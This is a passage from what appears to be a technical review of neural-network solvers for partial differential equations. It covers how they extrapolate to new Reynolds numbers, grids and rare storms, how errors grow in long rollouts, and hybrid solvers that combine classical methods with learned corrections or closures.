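The least-squares step accounts for nearly all of NOVA's advantage. When Wei and colleagues trained the same architecture on data alone for 500 passes, its error on the new starting patterns was 0.31 instead of 0.0046. The choice of architecture mattered much less, since a variant whose training loss was only average still reached 0.0060 with the least-squares step. NOVA and the U-Net therefore don't work from the same information, because NOVA partly solves each new problem while the U-Net has to predict the answer from past examples.

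This difference matters in design work, where an optimiser keeps proposing unfamiliar shapes. Wei and colleagues used each model to steer a program that generates fluidic chip layouts towards designs that need less pressure to drive the fluid. According to a classical solver, NOVA's guidance lowered the pressure drop by about 15% on average over ten designs. Guidance from the U-Net gave no significant improvement.

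*Structure-Preserving Learning Improves Geometry Generalization in Neural PDEs* (2026) trained its network on flows past fewer than four round obstacles in a square region, then tested it with up to six obstacles, square obstacles and longer regions. The network, which has some of the equations' structure built in, did substantially better than Transolver, a transformer for irregular meshes.

### A tenfold change in Reynolds number

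In *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, Shi (2026) trained networks on 4,000 simulations of a forced two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at 10,000. Each network received ten snapshots and predicted the next ten, one at a time. Shi also tested two methods that need no training. Persistence repeats the last snapshot, and nearest-neighbour copying finds the most similar snapshot in the training set and returns the one that followed it.

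| Method | Error at Re = 1,000 | Error at Re = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier operator | 1.1% | 46.7% |
| U-Net | 3.0% | 34.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour copying | | 41.0% |
| Persistence | | 61.1% |

The Fourier operator was more accurate than the U-Net on familiar flows but less accurate on new ones, where even copying from the training set beat it. A user who chose between the two networks by their ordinary test error would therefore have picked the worse one for new flows. Two variants of the Fourier operator did no better, with errors of 46% to 48%. At a Reynolds number of 100,000, the error was 59% for the U-Net, 63% for the Fourier operator and 65% for persistence.

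More training did not help at Re = 10,000 either. When Shi trained one of the U-Nets for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, its error there stayed at 33.9%, although its error on familiar flows fell from 3.3% to 1.5%.

These failures are less surprising given that the networks did not receive the viscosity as an input and trained only on flows with the same viscosity, so they could not learn from the data how the motion depends on it. The experiment does not show how well a network would extrapolate if it were trained on several Reynolds numbers and given each value as an input.

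Some information from the training flows did carry over to the higher Reynolds number. Shi built a more elaborate copying method, which uses a separate network to find similar snapshots and copies the change from one snapshot to the next. When the method was given the true state to match at each step, the copied changes pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to the true changes (1 would be perfect agreement). They were too small, averaging 41% of the true size, because fluctuations are stronger at the higher Reynolds number.

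### Learning the rate of change and the separate terms

One way to make the dependence on viscosity explicit is to keep viscosity outside the network. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators*, write the equation for incompressible flow as

∂u/∂t = −N(u) + ν∆u

where N is a network that learns the combined effect of the nonlinear term and the pressure. Ordinary finite differences compute ∆u, so a new value of ν needs no new learning.

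They compared three designs. The first, which is the usual one, predicts the next state directly. In the second, a network predicts the whole rate of change R(u), and the program computes the next state as u + ∆t R(u). The third separates the terms as in the equation above. They trained each design on 100 simulations, and the shifted test changed both the viscosity and the type of initial state. Each cell of the table gives the relative error on familiar problems, then the relative error after the shift.

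| Network | Next state | Rate of change | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier operator | 28% → 48% | 3.3% → 13% | 3.0% → 12% |
| U-Net | 95% → 82% | 10% → 28% | 8.9% → 27% |
| Transformer | 23% → 75% | 10% → 37% | 1.6% → 31% |
| Convolutional operator | 51% → 58% | 30% → 44% | 28% → 36% |
| U-shaped operator | 9.1% → 62% | 1.4% → 30% | 1.3% → 32% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning the rate of change. The current state is copied automatically, so the network only has to predict a small correction. If the state changes by 5% in a step and the network gets that change wrong by 10%, the new state is wrong by 0.5%. Also separating the terms reduced the Fourier operator's error on shifted conditions from 13% to 12%, which is within the variation between runs, and slightly increased the U-shaped operator's error. The design that predicts the rate of change is apparently not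 given the viscosity, so the new viscosities may have affected these flows only a little.

Separating the terms helped more in compressible flow, where the shift included a new value of the adiabatic index, a property of the gas. It cut the error under shifted conditions by 15% to 46% compared with learning the whole rate of change. But for three of the four networks it also increased the error on problems within the training range, from 2.5% to 6.0% for the Fourier operator, so for those networks the design makes sense only if they might be used outside that range.

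Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, used half of their simulation budget to generate training data from a simplified equation. For Navier-Stokes, they dropped the pressure and viscosity terms and kept the transport of the fluid by its own motion. In two dimensions, 24 of these simulations take about as long as one full simulation. They trained one network on both kinds, with a separate last layer for each.

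| Test | Full equation only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes 2D, trained viscosity (0.01) | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Navier-Stokes 2D, viscosity 0.05 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Navier-Stokes 2D, lowest viscosity | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, trained regime | 0.37% | 0.34% |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, strongly nonlinear regime | 2.00% | 1.97% |

Joint training reduced the Navier-Stokes errors by a factor of about three to four, both at the viscosity used in training and at new ones. Most of the gain was therefore a general improvement in accuracy, and only a small part was specific to the change in viscosity. A new parameter value does not always make prediction harder, since both networks were more accurate at the lowest viscosity than at the one they had trained on. The paper gives this lowest viscosity as 0.001 in its text and 0.0001 in its table of results.

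For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of flame fronts and thin films, the training solutions started from short waves, which mostly died away. The shifted test started from long, strong waves that grew into chaos, and the error rose more than fivefold with either kind of training. The simplified equation leaves out the nonlinear term in this case, so the additional simulations gave the network no information about nonlinear growth.

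### Evaluating an operator on a new grid

Unlike these shifts, a change of grid leaves the physical problem the same. Li, Kovachki and colleagues reported that a Fourier operator trained on a coarse grid also worked on finer ones without further training, which researchers call zero-shot super-resolution. This would save a great deal of computation, since training solutions take much more computation to produce on fine grids.

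Super-resolution, which means running a network on a finer grid than it was trained on, relies on discretisation invariance. A network has this property if its output converges to a definite function as its input points get denser. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) uses this to bound the error on a new grid by the error on the training grid plus discretisation errors that vanish as the grids get finer. The bound is reassuring if the training grid is already fine, but it gives little assurance for a coarse one, where super-resolution would save the most computation.

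Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, show that super-resolution is not an immediate consequence of discretisation invariance. Discretisation invariance concerns the resolution of the input, while super-resolution requires correct outputs at points where the training data contained no solution values. *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator* (2026) still presents super-resolution as following immediately from discretisation invariance.

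Their counterexample uses operators that multiply one fixed output shape by a single number computed from the input. One training example reveals the shape at every training point, so a learner can make the error there exactly zero. Between those points, the shape could be anything. If the test grid is m times as fine as the training grid, then for any learning method, some operator of this kind gives

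mean squared error ≥ (a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

where a is the smallest size that the input takes at any point. With a = 1 and a grid four times as fine, the root-mean-square error is at least 0.43, however many examples the method trains on. PINNs have a similar problem when a residual is small only at the sampled points.

Real solutions are usually smoother than this. Subedi and Tewari prove that super-resolution is possible if the true and predicted solutions are both Hölder continuous, meaning that their values at two points a distance d apart differ by at most c dᵅ for some constants c and α. Solutions of many equations similar to the heat equation satisfy this condition. The error at a new point is then at most the error at the nearest training point, a distance d away, plus 2c dᵅ. With c = 10 and α = 1, this extra term can be as large as 0.16 on a grid of 64 points per unit of length, so the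 guarantee is weak for solutions with steep gradients.

### Aliasing

A grid with 64 points per period can represent waves with up to 32 full cycles per period, or wave number 32. On this grid, a cosine wave of number 40 takes the same values as one of number 24. For example, one grid point from the start, wave 40 has advanced by 225 degrees and wave 24 by 135 degrees, and the cosine of both angles is −0.707. This is called aliasing. In general, a wave of number n between 32 and 64 appears as one of number 64 − n.

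Aliasing can make the same Fourier operator compute different things on different grids. Suppose one of its layers contains a wave with 28 cycles across the domain, and the nonlinear function squares it, producing a wave with 56 cycles. On a 64-point grid, this new wave looks the same as one with 8 cycles, a low frequency that the next layer multiplies by its learned weights. On a 128-point grid, it still has 56 cycles, and the next Fourier step discards it. If the operator was trained on the coarse grid, its weights may have adapted to the false 8-cycle wave, which is missing on the finer grid.

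In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested the Fourier operator on Darcy flow, Burgers' equation and Navier-Stokes flow. A finer grid has more points and can also represent shorter waves, so they tested these two changes separately.

To change only the number of grid points, they removed all waves above wavenumber 8 from the Darcy data, trained on a 16 × 16 grid, and tested on grids of up to 128 × 128 points. The predictions contained errors above wavenumber 8, although neither the training nor the test data had any waves there. To change only the waves, they kept the grid at 128 × 128, trained on data without waves above wavenumber 8, and tested on data that included shorter waves. The high-frequency errors grew as the difference between the training and test cutoffs increased. Both failures also occurred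 for the other two equations.

Changing the grid in the normal way made the average loss vary across test grids by a factor of about 1 for Darcy flow, 2 for Burgers' equation and 10 for Navier-Stokes. The original claim therefore roughly holds for Darcy flow if one looks only at the average loss, although *DyMixOp* (2025) found that the Fourier operator's error on Darcy flow grew as the test grid became finer. A stable average can also hide errors that matter, because the velocity in Darcy flow is proportional to the slope of the pressure. In a region of length 1, a false wave with 50 cycles and an amplitude of 0.001 barely affects the pressure, but its slope reaches 0.31. If the true pressure is a single cycle of a wave with amplitude 1, that is 5% of its steepest slope.

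Sakarvadia and colleagues tried two earlier remedies. Adding the equation's residual to the loss made the results worse, and giving the residual more weight made them worse still. The other remedy limits the network to the waves that the training grid can represent. A convolutional operator of this kind converts every input to the training grid and converts the output back. It produced no false waves but also missed the true short waves, so its output contains no more detail than an interpolated coarse solution.

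Their own remedy is to train on several grids at once, using many coarse solutions, which are quick to compute, and a few fine ones, which are slow. They report that this greatly improves accuracy across grids without adding much computation to training. Subedi and Tewari point out that such a network no longer performs zero-shot super-resolution, because it was trained on fine solutions. This hardly matters to an engineer who can compute a few fine solutions.

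Error can also rise when the number of points describing a boundary differs from the number used in training. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), a network trained with 669 boundary points had an error of 0.68%, which rose to 3.15% with 1,004 points and to 8.37% with 286. A masking procedure, which presumably hides some of the points during training, reduced the last two errors to 1.44% and 3.11%.

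### Cyclones missing from the training record

Learned weather models test these ideas on a much larger scale. The atmosphere follows the equations of fluid flow, with added terms for heat, moisture and rotation, and the models are trained on decades of reconstructed global weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next to forecast several days ahead. The most destructive storms are so rare that a future one may be stronger than any in the training data.

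In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately withheld strong cyclones from some of the training data for FourCastNet, a weather model built on Fourier operators. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers trained one version on the full record, another with all Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed, and others with those cyclones removed from only one ocean basin. They then tested all versions on Category 5 storms.

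The version whose training data included only weaker cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones accurately, even though the same equations govern both. Its accuracy on global weather as a whole was similar to that of the full version, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the gap. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one basin kept some skill there, because what they had learned from strong cyclones in other basins carried over.

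*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites this work and Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of record-breaking weather as evidence that learned models' success may depend on how well their training data represents the conditions being forecast. It then evaluates three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The versions adapted for operational forecasting improved on the European weather centre's classical ensemble forecast by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. This does not contradict the result of Sun and colleagues, because nobody had removed strong cyclones from these models' training data.

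A storm can also be rare because of its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined forecasts for 2020 to 2024 by Pangu-Weather, an earlier learned model. Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than classical models overall, but did poorly on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

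## Error growth in long simulations

Most networks for unsteady flow, like the learned weather models, use each prediction as the input for the next. A simulation produced this way is called a rollout. The rollout error is its difference from the reference solution after a given number of steps.

During training, every input is a snapshot from a classical solver. In a rollout, only the first input comes from the solver. Each later input is the network's previous prediction, which contains the errors accumulated so far. The inputs therefore drift away from the training data, even when the network was trained on exactly the same kind of problem.

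### How errors add up

Suppose each step adds a new error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most a. If the run starts from an exact state, the error is at most e after one step, e + ae after two, and after n steps

Eₙ = e (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = e (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

or simply ne when a = 1. With a one-step error of 0.1%, this gives:

| Amplification a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
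|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65% | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1.05 | 1.3% | 21% | 260% |

After ten steps the three cases are still close together, so a short test says little about a long run.

The 260% should not be taken literally, because the estimate assumes that the error is small enough for its effect on the next step to be proportional to its size. Two unrelated snapshots of the same turbulence, with no mean flow, differ by about 140% of their size, so the error of a rollout that still looks like the flow levels off near 140%. With a = 1.05, the formula passes 100% at step 81, and it becomes unreliable well before that. The formula also assumes that e stays constant, but a network tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs.

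A single number a can also hide temporary growth. For example, an error might have two components, x and y, with each step replacing x by 0.9x + y and y by 0.9y. In the long run, both components shrink by about 10% per step. But if x starts at 0 and y at 1, the error grows almost fourfold in the first ten steps before it decays. Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, argue that this kind of growth causes much of the error in rollouts of a few hundred steps. To discourage it, they add two penalties to the loss, one for growth within a step and one for growth across successive steps.

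One of their tests was the Korteweg-de Vries equation, a model of shallow-water waves. It is not chaotic, so any divergence comes from the network. They trained the networks on stretches of 200 steps and ran them for up to 5,000. A U-Net with the penalties was slightly less accurate than one without them at first, but more accurate later. However, the theorem behind the method assumes that every step shrinks errors, which cannot be true of an accurate model of turbulence.

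### Trajectories and statistics

In a turbulent flow, the equations themselves amplify errors. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran direct simulations of forced three-dimensional turbulence from two velocity fields that differed by 0.1%. The difference grew by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.15 turnover times of the large eddies. The correlation between the two flows stayed above 0.9 for seven turnover times and fell below 0.5 after ten. At that growth rate, making the initial difference ten times smaller would delay the divergence by only another 2.6 turnover times.

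So no solver, learned or classical, can follow the exact trajectory of such a flow for long, and it makes little sense to demand this of a network. Doing so can even be harmful, because once the future is unpredictable, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the average of all possible futures, which is a smooth field unlike any of them.

The fair way to judge a long run is by its statistics, which include the energy spectrum (how much kinetic energy the eddies of each size hold), the mean velocity at each distance from a wall, the strength of the fluctuations, and conserved quantities such as total mass. Engineers usually need these statistics too, since average drag depends on them and not on where a particular eddy is at a given moment. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification and stability of neural operators for prediction of three-dimensional turbulence*,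 use the same test and report that some variants of the Fourier operator were statistically steadier than a conventional large-eddy simulation.

Dai and colleagues describe three ways a rollout can go wrong. The energy can blow up. The flow can freeze, so that each prediction nearly repeats the one before. Or the flow can keep moving with a plausible total energy while its statistics drift. A check on energy alone misses the last two. In a rollout from one of their networks, the energy stayed in a plausible range for 674 steps, but the flow had stopped moving at step 86.

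A model can also get an average right because its errors cancel. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) counted intense vortices in a chaotic two-dimensional flow, starting many runs from slightly different versions of each of 48 initial states. One U-Net got the overall frequency of these vortices right to within 0.5%, but it predicted too many from some initial states and too few from others. The excess and the shortfall each came to about 41% of the true frequency, compared with about 7% for a classical solver on a coarse 64 × 64 grid.

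From one initial state, some of the nearby reference runs produced a lasting vortex and others did not. Of the eleven learned models compared, ten predicted no vortex in the runs that had one. The eleventh predicted every vortex but also gave frequent false alarms. Anyone using such a model to warn of extreme events would need to know how often it misses events and gives false alarms, as well as the overall count.

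### Why networks amplify errors

Chaos makes a rollout lose the exact trajectory, but it doesn't explain why the rollout blows up. Dai and colleagues' ordinary U-Net failed after 21 steps, about one turnover time, during which chaos would multiply a small error by only about 2.5. To find the cause, Dai and colleagues slightly perturbed a flow field and measured how much a single step multiplied the perturbation in the direct simulation and in the network.

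| Perturbation | Direct simulation | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly in the smallest eddies | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| Shaped like the network's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| The worst found for each | 1.04 | 2.86 |

In the true flow, friction removes more than half of a small-scale disturbance in one step, but the network keeps all of it. The network also nearly triples some disturbances, which the true flow does not do. The training data contain only states that occur in the real flow, so they do not show how the flow would respond to a slightly different state. Across seven networks, those with larger worst-case amplification tended to fail sooner (rank correlation −0.93), though seven is a small sample.

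Errors in fine detail are a second source of trouble, though they barely affect the usual error measure. If a velocity field consists of a wave of amplitude 1 and a ripple of amplitude 0.001, a network that leaves out the ripple has a relative L2 error of 0.1%. But the nonlinear term multiplies waves together, and the product of two ripples with 50 and 53 cycles contains a wave with 3 cycles, so mistakes in the fine detail gradually reach the large scales. In three-dimensional turbulence, the smallest eddies also turn the flow's energy into heat, so a network that gets them wrong can upset the energy balance. Near the scale of these eddies, the error of Dai and colleagues' U-Net reached three times the size of the true signal.

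*PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) identified the neglect of faint detail as the main limit on accurate rollouts. Dai and colleagues found that this neglect affected a run's statistics more than its time of failure. The findings are compatible because Lippe and colleagues measured how long a rollout stayed close to the reference, not how long it stayed physically plausible.

### Training on imperfect inputs

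The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the training inputs but not to the targets, so that the network learns to remove the noise. This is nearly correct for noise in the smallest eddies, since friction in the fluid also removes most of it. But the network's own errors lie mostly in the large eddies, where the true flow would carry them forward almost unchanged, so a network that learns to remove them no longer responds like the fluid.

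Li and colleagues observed a side effect of training on noisy inputs in DPOT, a transformer. DPOT had a smaller rollout error than a version trained without noise, but its runs from nearby initial states stayed closer together than they should have. Such a model would make the flow look more predictable than it is.

Another remedy, called unrolled training, is to train the network over several steps. The network runs for perhaps four steps, the loss adds up their errors, and training adjusts the parameters to account for how early steps affect later ones. This improves accuracy over the number of steps used in training but does not guarantee accuracy beyond that number, and unrolling more steps of a three-dimensional flow takes a great deal of memory. A variant that needs less memory, the pushforward trick, lets the network take one step and then trains it only on the next, starting from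 the network's own output.

In all three methods, the target is still the future of the original, exact state. Dai and colleagues instead use a direct simulation to compute what the fluid would do from the imperfect state. Of their 242 imperfect states, some came from the network's own rollouts, some from a search for inputs that make it freeze or amplify errors, and some from small disturbances that the true flow either amplifies slightly or damps strongly. The table compares the methods on the same U-Net, with 20 steps per turnover time. Enstrophy is the mean squared rotation of the fluid, which depends mainly on small eddies.

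| Training method | Error at step 15 | Steps until blowup or freeze | Enstrophy, as a multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, exact inputs | 350% | 21 | 932 |
| Added noise | 128% | 29 | 576 |
| Pushforward trick | 114% | 24 | 1,771 |
| Four-step training | 83% | 89 | 33 |
| Iterative refinement | 103% | 88 | 18 |
| True futures of imperfect states | 74% | 721 | 7.4 |

When Dai and colleagues used the same amount of simulation to produce ordinary training snapshots, the network lasted 47 steps, so the gain does not come simply from more data.

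The best network ran for 36 turnover times, but its enstrophy was more than seven times too high and its error passed 100% within about one turnover time. By comparison, the correlation between two direct simulations that start 5% apart takes six turnover times to fall to 0.5. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the network does not receive the random force that drives the flow. The method helped the Fourier operator much less, raising its time to failure from 17 steps to 35, after which it still froze. These results are all for turbulence in a periodic box at a low Reynolds number.

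Training on the equation is a further option, and LESnets stayed stable over long rollouts that way.

### Iterative refinement

PDE-Refiner targets the faint detail that ordinary training neglects. The network first predicts the next state in the usual way. The program then adds a little random noise to this prediction, which hides any detail fainter than the noise. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts it. These steps are repeated several times with less and less noise, so each pass has to restore fainter detail than the one before.

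Lippe and colleagues tested this on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation by measuring how long a rollout stayed highly correlated with the reference. An ordinary U-Net's rollout did so for 75 seconds of simulated time, and PDE-Refiner's for 90 seconds with one refinement pass and 98 with three. A U-Net with four times as many parameters reached only 80 seconds, and the pushforward trick gave no improvement. PDE-Refiner lost its advantage on a coarse grid of 32 points, which cannot represent the finest waves. This supports the explanation that the gain comes from fine detail.

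On a two-dimensional turbulent flow, the gain was smaller, from 9.7 to 10.7 time units. Three refinement passes also make each step take four times as long. Refinement makes individual steps more accurate across all scales, but it does not limit how far errors can grow. In Dai and colleagues' three-dimensional test, a later method of this type delayed failure from step 21 to step 88.

More recent refinement methods directly target long-run behaviour. Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026) point out in *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* that existing methods trade short-term accuracy against long-term plausibility, usually through a setting that the developer tunes by hand. Their network, which also refines its own outputs, balances the two without such a setting.

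### Taking fewer steps and training on statistics

The total error also depends on the length of the time step. Halving the step doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same period, so the total error grows unless the error per step also falls by half. With very long steps, successive states have little in common and the network has a harder function to learn. Zou and colleagues found that both very short and very long steps reduce accuracy.

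Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-time turbulence prediction at fine time steps using multi-stride neural operators*, avoid the choice by predicting several steps ahead at once. Separate networks predict the state one, two, four or more steps later from the same flow field, and a smaller network fills in the times between. Only the furthest prediction becomes the next input, so if it is eight steps ahead, the program feeds back a prediction one eighth as often. The researchers then train the smaller network on long rollouts with a loss that includes statistics such as mean velocity, fluctuation strength and the distribution of energy over eddy sizes.

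The baseline for the new method was a transformer that takes one short step at a time, with each step covering 10 time steps of the direct simulation. In channel flow, the transformer's errors in fluctuation strength and turbulent shear stress exceeded 100%, and the new method reduced them by more than 98%. In a periodic box, the transformer's error in the energy spectrum also exceeded 100%, and the new method reduced it by more than 99%.

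These are large improvements, but the tests measure many of the same statistics that the loss includes. Good results therefore do not guarantee that other properties, such as the frequency of rare events, are right. The networks were also trained and tested under the same boundary conditions and driving force, so their accuracy when either changes is untested.

### Conservation by construction

Some properties can be made exact whatever the network's parameters are. For example, the network can predict how much mass crosses each face between neighbouring grid cells, as in a finite-volume method. The program subtracts that amount from one cell and adds it to the next, so the total mass cannot change, apart from rounding. In two dimensions, the flow can be kept incompressible by having the network predict a streamfunction and computing the velocity from it.

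A penalty in the loss is weaker, because it only reduces violations on the training examples. In simulations of very thin gases, a learned formula that produces physically impossible states can crash the solver that uses it, and Roohi (2026) stresses in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* that such penalties do not prevent this.

The evidence on long simulations is mixed. In *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025), networks without physical constraints gained substantial spurious momentum when simulating decaying turbulence. A network that conserved mass and momentum and preserved rotation and reflection symmetry came closest to the true energy spectrum.

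In other tests, exact conservation made almost no difference. Dai and colleagues corrected every output of their U-Net to make it incompressible, and the run failed at step 14 instead of step 13. Lippe and colleagues restored the exact total mass after each step and removed the highest frequencies, and the rollout stayed accurate for 75 seconds, the same as without these changes.

Conservation rules out only one kind of error. A network can conserve the total amount of dye in a flow and still move the dye at twice the correct speed. A cap on kinetic energy would prevent a blowup, but the network could still wrongly predict a flow that stops changing. In a flow with a driving force and friction, energy is not conserved. It stays roughly level only because the two effects balance on average, and the network has to learn that balance.

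### Choosing a network by its short-term error

Huang and colleagues list one-step error among the measures that papers commonly report instead of the one that matters to the user, which in long simulations is the rollout error. In several experiments, the two errors rank the models differently.

Of the U-Nets that Dai and colleagues tested, the one that lasted longest had the largest one-step error, 1.7 times that of the version that failed after 21 steps. In *GKFieldFlow* (2026), which simulates turbulence in plasma, two versions of a network had similar errors for a single prediction, but one behaved much better in long rollouts. When Lippe and colleagues gave their U-Net two past snapshots instead of one, its next-step predictions improved, but the time its rollouts stayed accurate fell from 75 to 62 seconds. This happened because the network had learned to rely on the difference between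 the two snapshots, and errors in that difference build up quickly.

Even a rollout error can mislead if the rollout is too short. Li and colleagues separate it into two parts by running the reference solver for one step from the network's own state. If N is one step of the network, S one step of the solver, û the network's state and u the true one, then

error after the step = [N(û) − S(û)] + [S(û) − S(u)]

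The first bracket is the error the network has just made. The second is the existing error after the true dynamics have acted on it. Over short periods, the true dynamics can shrink old errors enough to hide new ones.

This happened with the Fourier operator, which had the smallest rollout error of the tested models for the first 100 steps. After step 140, some of its runs from 3 of the 48 initial states blew up. In the worst case, 50 of 256 nearby runs did. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 runs had almost the same total error as the other 206, but the network was consistently adding more new error to them. A developer could have seen this difference before any run failed by occasionally running the reference solver for a single step.

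## Classical solvers with a learned component

A hybrid solver runs a classical solver throughout, rather than only for occasional checks, and uses a neural network for one component. What the rest of the solver can still guarantee depends on which component is learned, so Huang and colleagues group hybrid solvers by where they use learning and give a different main risk for each type.

### Correcting a coarse simulation

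The simplest hybrid runs a classical solver on a coarse grid and adds a correction after every step. If P is one coarse step and C is a network, then

u* = P(u)

new u = u* + C(u*)

Take the heated rod again, with h = 1/4 and r = 0.4. When the rod starts from sin(πx), one coarse step multiplies the temperature by 0.7657, but the exact factor is 0.7813. Adding 0.0204u* makes up the difference. After four steps the middle value is then 0.3727, which is exact, instead of 0.3437. When the rod starts from sin(2πx), the coarse factor is 0.2 and the exact one is 0.3727, so the correction has to be 0.8635u*. A correction computed from the value at a single point cannot be right for both rods. One that also uses the two neighbouring points can:

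C(u*)ᵢ = 0.8635 u*ᵢ − 0.5962 (u*ᵢ₋₁ + u*ᵢ₊₁)

This formula is correct for both starting shapes and for any mixture of them. In a fluid, the right correction also depends on the flow, so researchers use a nonlinear network with many more parameters.

The same formula can make a sound solver much less accurate. Suppose the rod starts from sin(3πx), which was not among the shapes used to find the two coefficients. By t = 0.1 the true temperature has fallen to 0.01% of its starting size, while the uncorrected coarse solver gives 1.8% and the corrected solver gives 96%. The corrected solver multiplies this shape by −0.99 at every step, and with slightly different coefficients the factor would pass −1 and the simulation would blow up.

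### Training through the solver

A correction also changes the states that the solver passes to the next step, so training has to include states that the network's own corrections have altered. In *Solver-in-the-Loop*, Um, Brand and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters. They trained one set of networks on stored runs of the uncorrected coarse solver and another with unrolled training, which runs the solver and the network together for many steps (32 for a two-dimensional wake) and compares the results with a fine simulation. Unrolled training requires a differentiable solver.

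The table gives mean absolute errors in velocity, on test flows whose parameters differed from those in training.

| Flow | No correction | Trained on stored runs | Trained through the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake behind a cylinder, 2D | 0.146 | 0.049 | 0.013 |
| Buoyant flow, 2D | 1.59 | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Burgers with random forcing | 0.248 | 0.159 | 0.158 |
| Wake behind a cylinder, 3D | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.130 |

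In the two-dimensional wake, training through the solver cut the remaining error almost fourfold. It made no difference when a random force drove the flow, because the state at one moment then does little to predict the state many steps later. In three dimensions, the correction removed only about 22% of the coarse solver's error, but the network trained on stored runs did not consistently keep the flow stable. Um and colleagues report that this corrected simulation ran 68 times faster than the fine one. However, it was far less accurate, and the fine one ran on an ordinary processor.

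### Learned discretisation

A network can also replace part of the formula that the solver uses for derivatives. Bar-Sinai, Hoyer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning data driven discretizations for partial differential equations*, did this for Burgers' equation. An ordinary scheme estimates the slope of the solution between two cells as a weighted sum of nearby values,

∂u/∂x ≈ α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α₆u₆

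with fixed weights that come from fitting a polynomial. Polynomials overshoot near a steep front. In the learned version, a network computes the weights from the surrounding values, so they can be different at a front and away from it. The method then adjusts the weights so that the error still shrinks as the grid gets finer.

The rest of the solver is an ordinary finite-volume method. It uses the slopes to compute the flow through each cell face, so only external forcing can change the total of u, whatever weights the network returns. The learned scheme worked on grids 4 to 8 times coarser than standard finite differences could use. But a low training loss did not guarantee a stable simulation, and many networks became unstable without the conservation constraint.

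In *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (2021), Kochkov, Smith and colleagues extended the idea to two-dimensional turbulence. Their network computes the weights for interpolating velocity to the cell faces. On a 64 × 64 grid, the solver stayed close to the reference flow for as long as a classical solver with a grid about ten times finer in each direction. The network needed 150 times as many arithmetic operations as the classical solver on the same grid, but on a chip built for machine learning each step took only 12 times as long. The coarser grid has a tenth as many points in each direction and needs a tenth as many time steps, which cuts the work by a factor of 1,000, so the net speed-up is 1,000/12, or about 80. A later re-test against a stronger classical solver found a smaller advantage.

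The solver was trained on forced turbulence at a Reynolds number of 1,000, but it also worked on decaying turbulence and on forced turbulence at a Reynolds number of 4,000. In both cases it matched a classical solver on a grid about seven times finer. Kochkov and colleagues halved the grid spacing for the higher Reynolds number. Because the smallest eddies in two dimensions shrink like 1/√Re, those eddies covered about as many grid points as in training. A hybrid solver computes the viscous term from the equation, whereas the purely learned networks that Shi tested did not receive the viscosity as an input.

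Kochkov and colleagues also trained a network to add a correction after each step, as in the rod example. It matched a grid 8 times finer, compared with 10 times for the learned interpolation. But the learned interpolation acts inside a finite-volume scheme that balances momentum and keeps the flow incompressible. The formula for an added correction doesn't prevent it from creating momentum, so a developer has to build in the momentum balance or test for it. Huang and colleagues warn that a correction can also make a long simulation drift while lowering the average error.

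### Learned turbulence and cloud models

In the methods so far, the equations are known and a fine simulation supplies the right answer. Sometimes, though, the solver's equations are incomplete. The RANS equations contain six unknown averages, and a global atmosphere model's grid cells are much larger than most clouds. A closure is a formula or network that supplies the missing terms from the resolved flow.

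A learned closure is harder to check because it becomes part of the equations. If it predicts too much turbulent friction, the solver will accurately solve the wrong equations, and the residual will be tiny. Finding the mistake requires comparing the result with measurements or with a simulation that resolves the physics the closure approximates.

In *A Surrogate-Augmented Symbolic CFD-Driven Training Framework*, Fang, Waschkowski and colleagues (2025) learn closures for turbulence and heat flux in RANS solvers. Their program generates candidate formulas, runs the flow solver with each one, compares the results with reference data and recombines the best candidates. Because the comparison uses the solver's output, the target can be any quantity an engineer cares about, and a few measurements may be enough. The program also discards formulas that make the solver fail.

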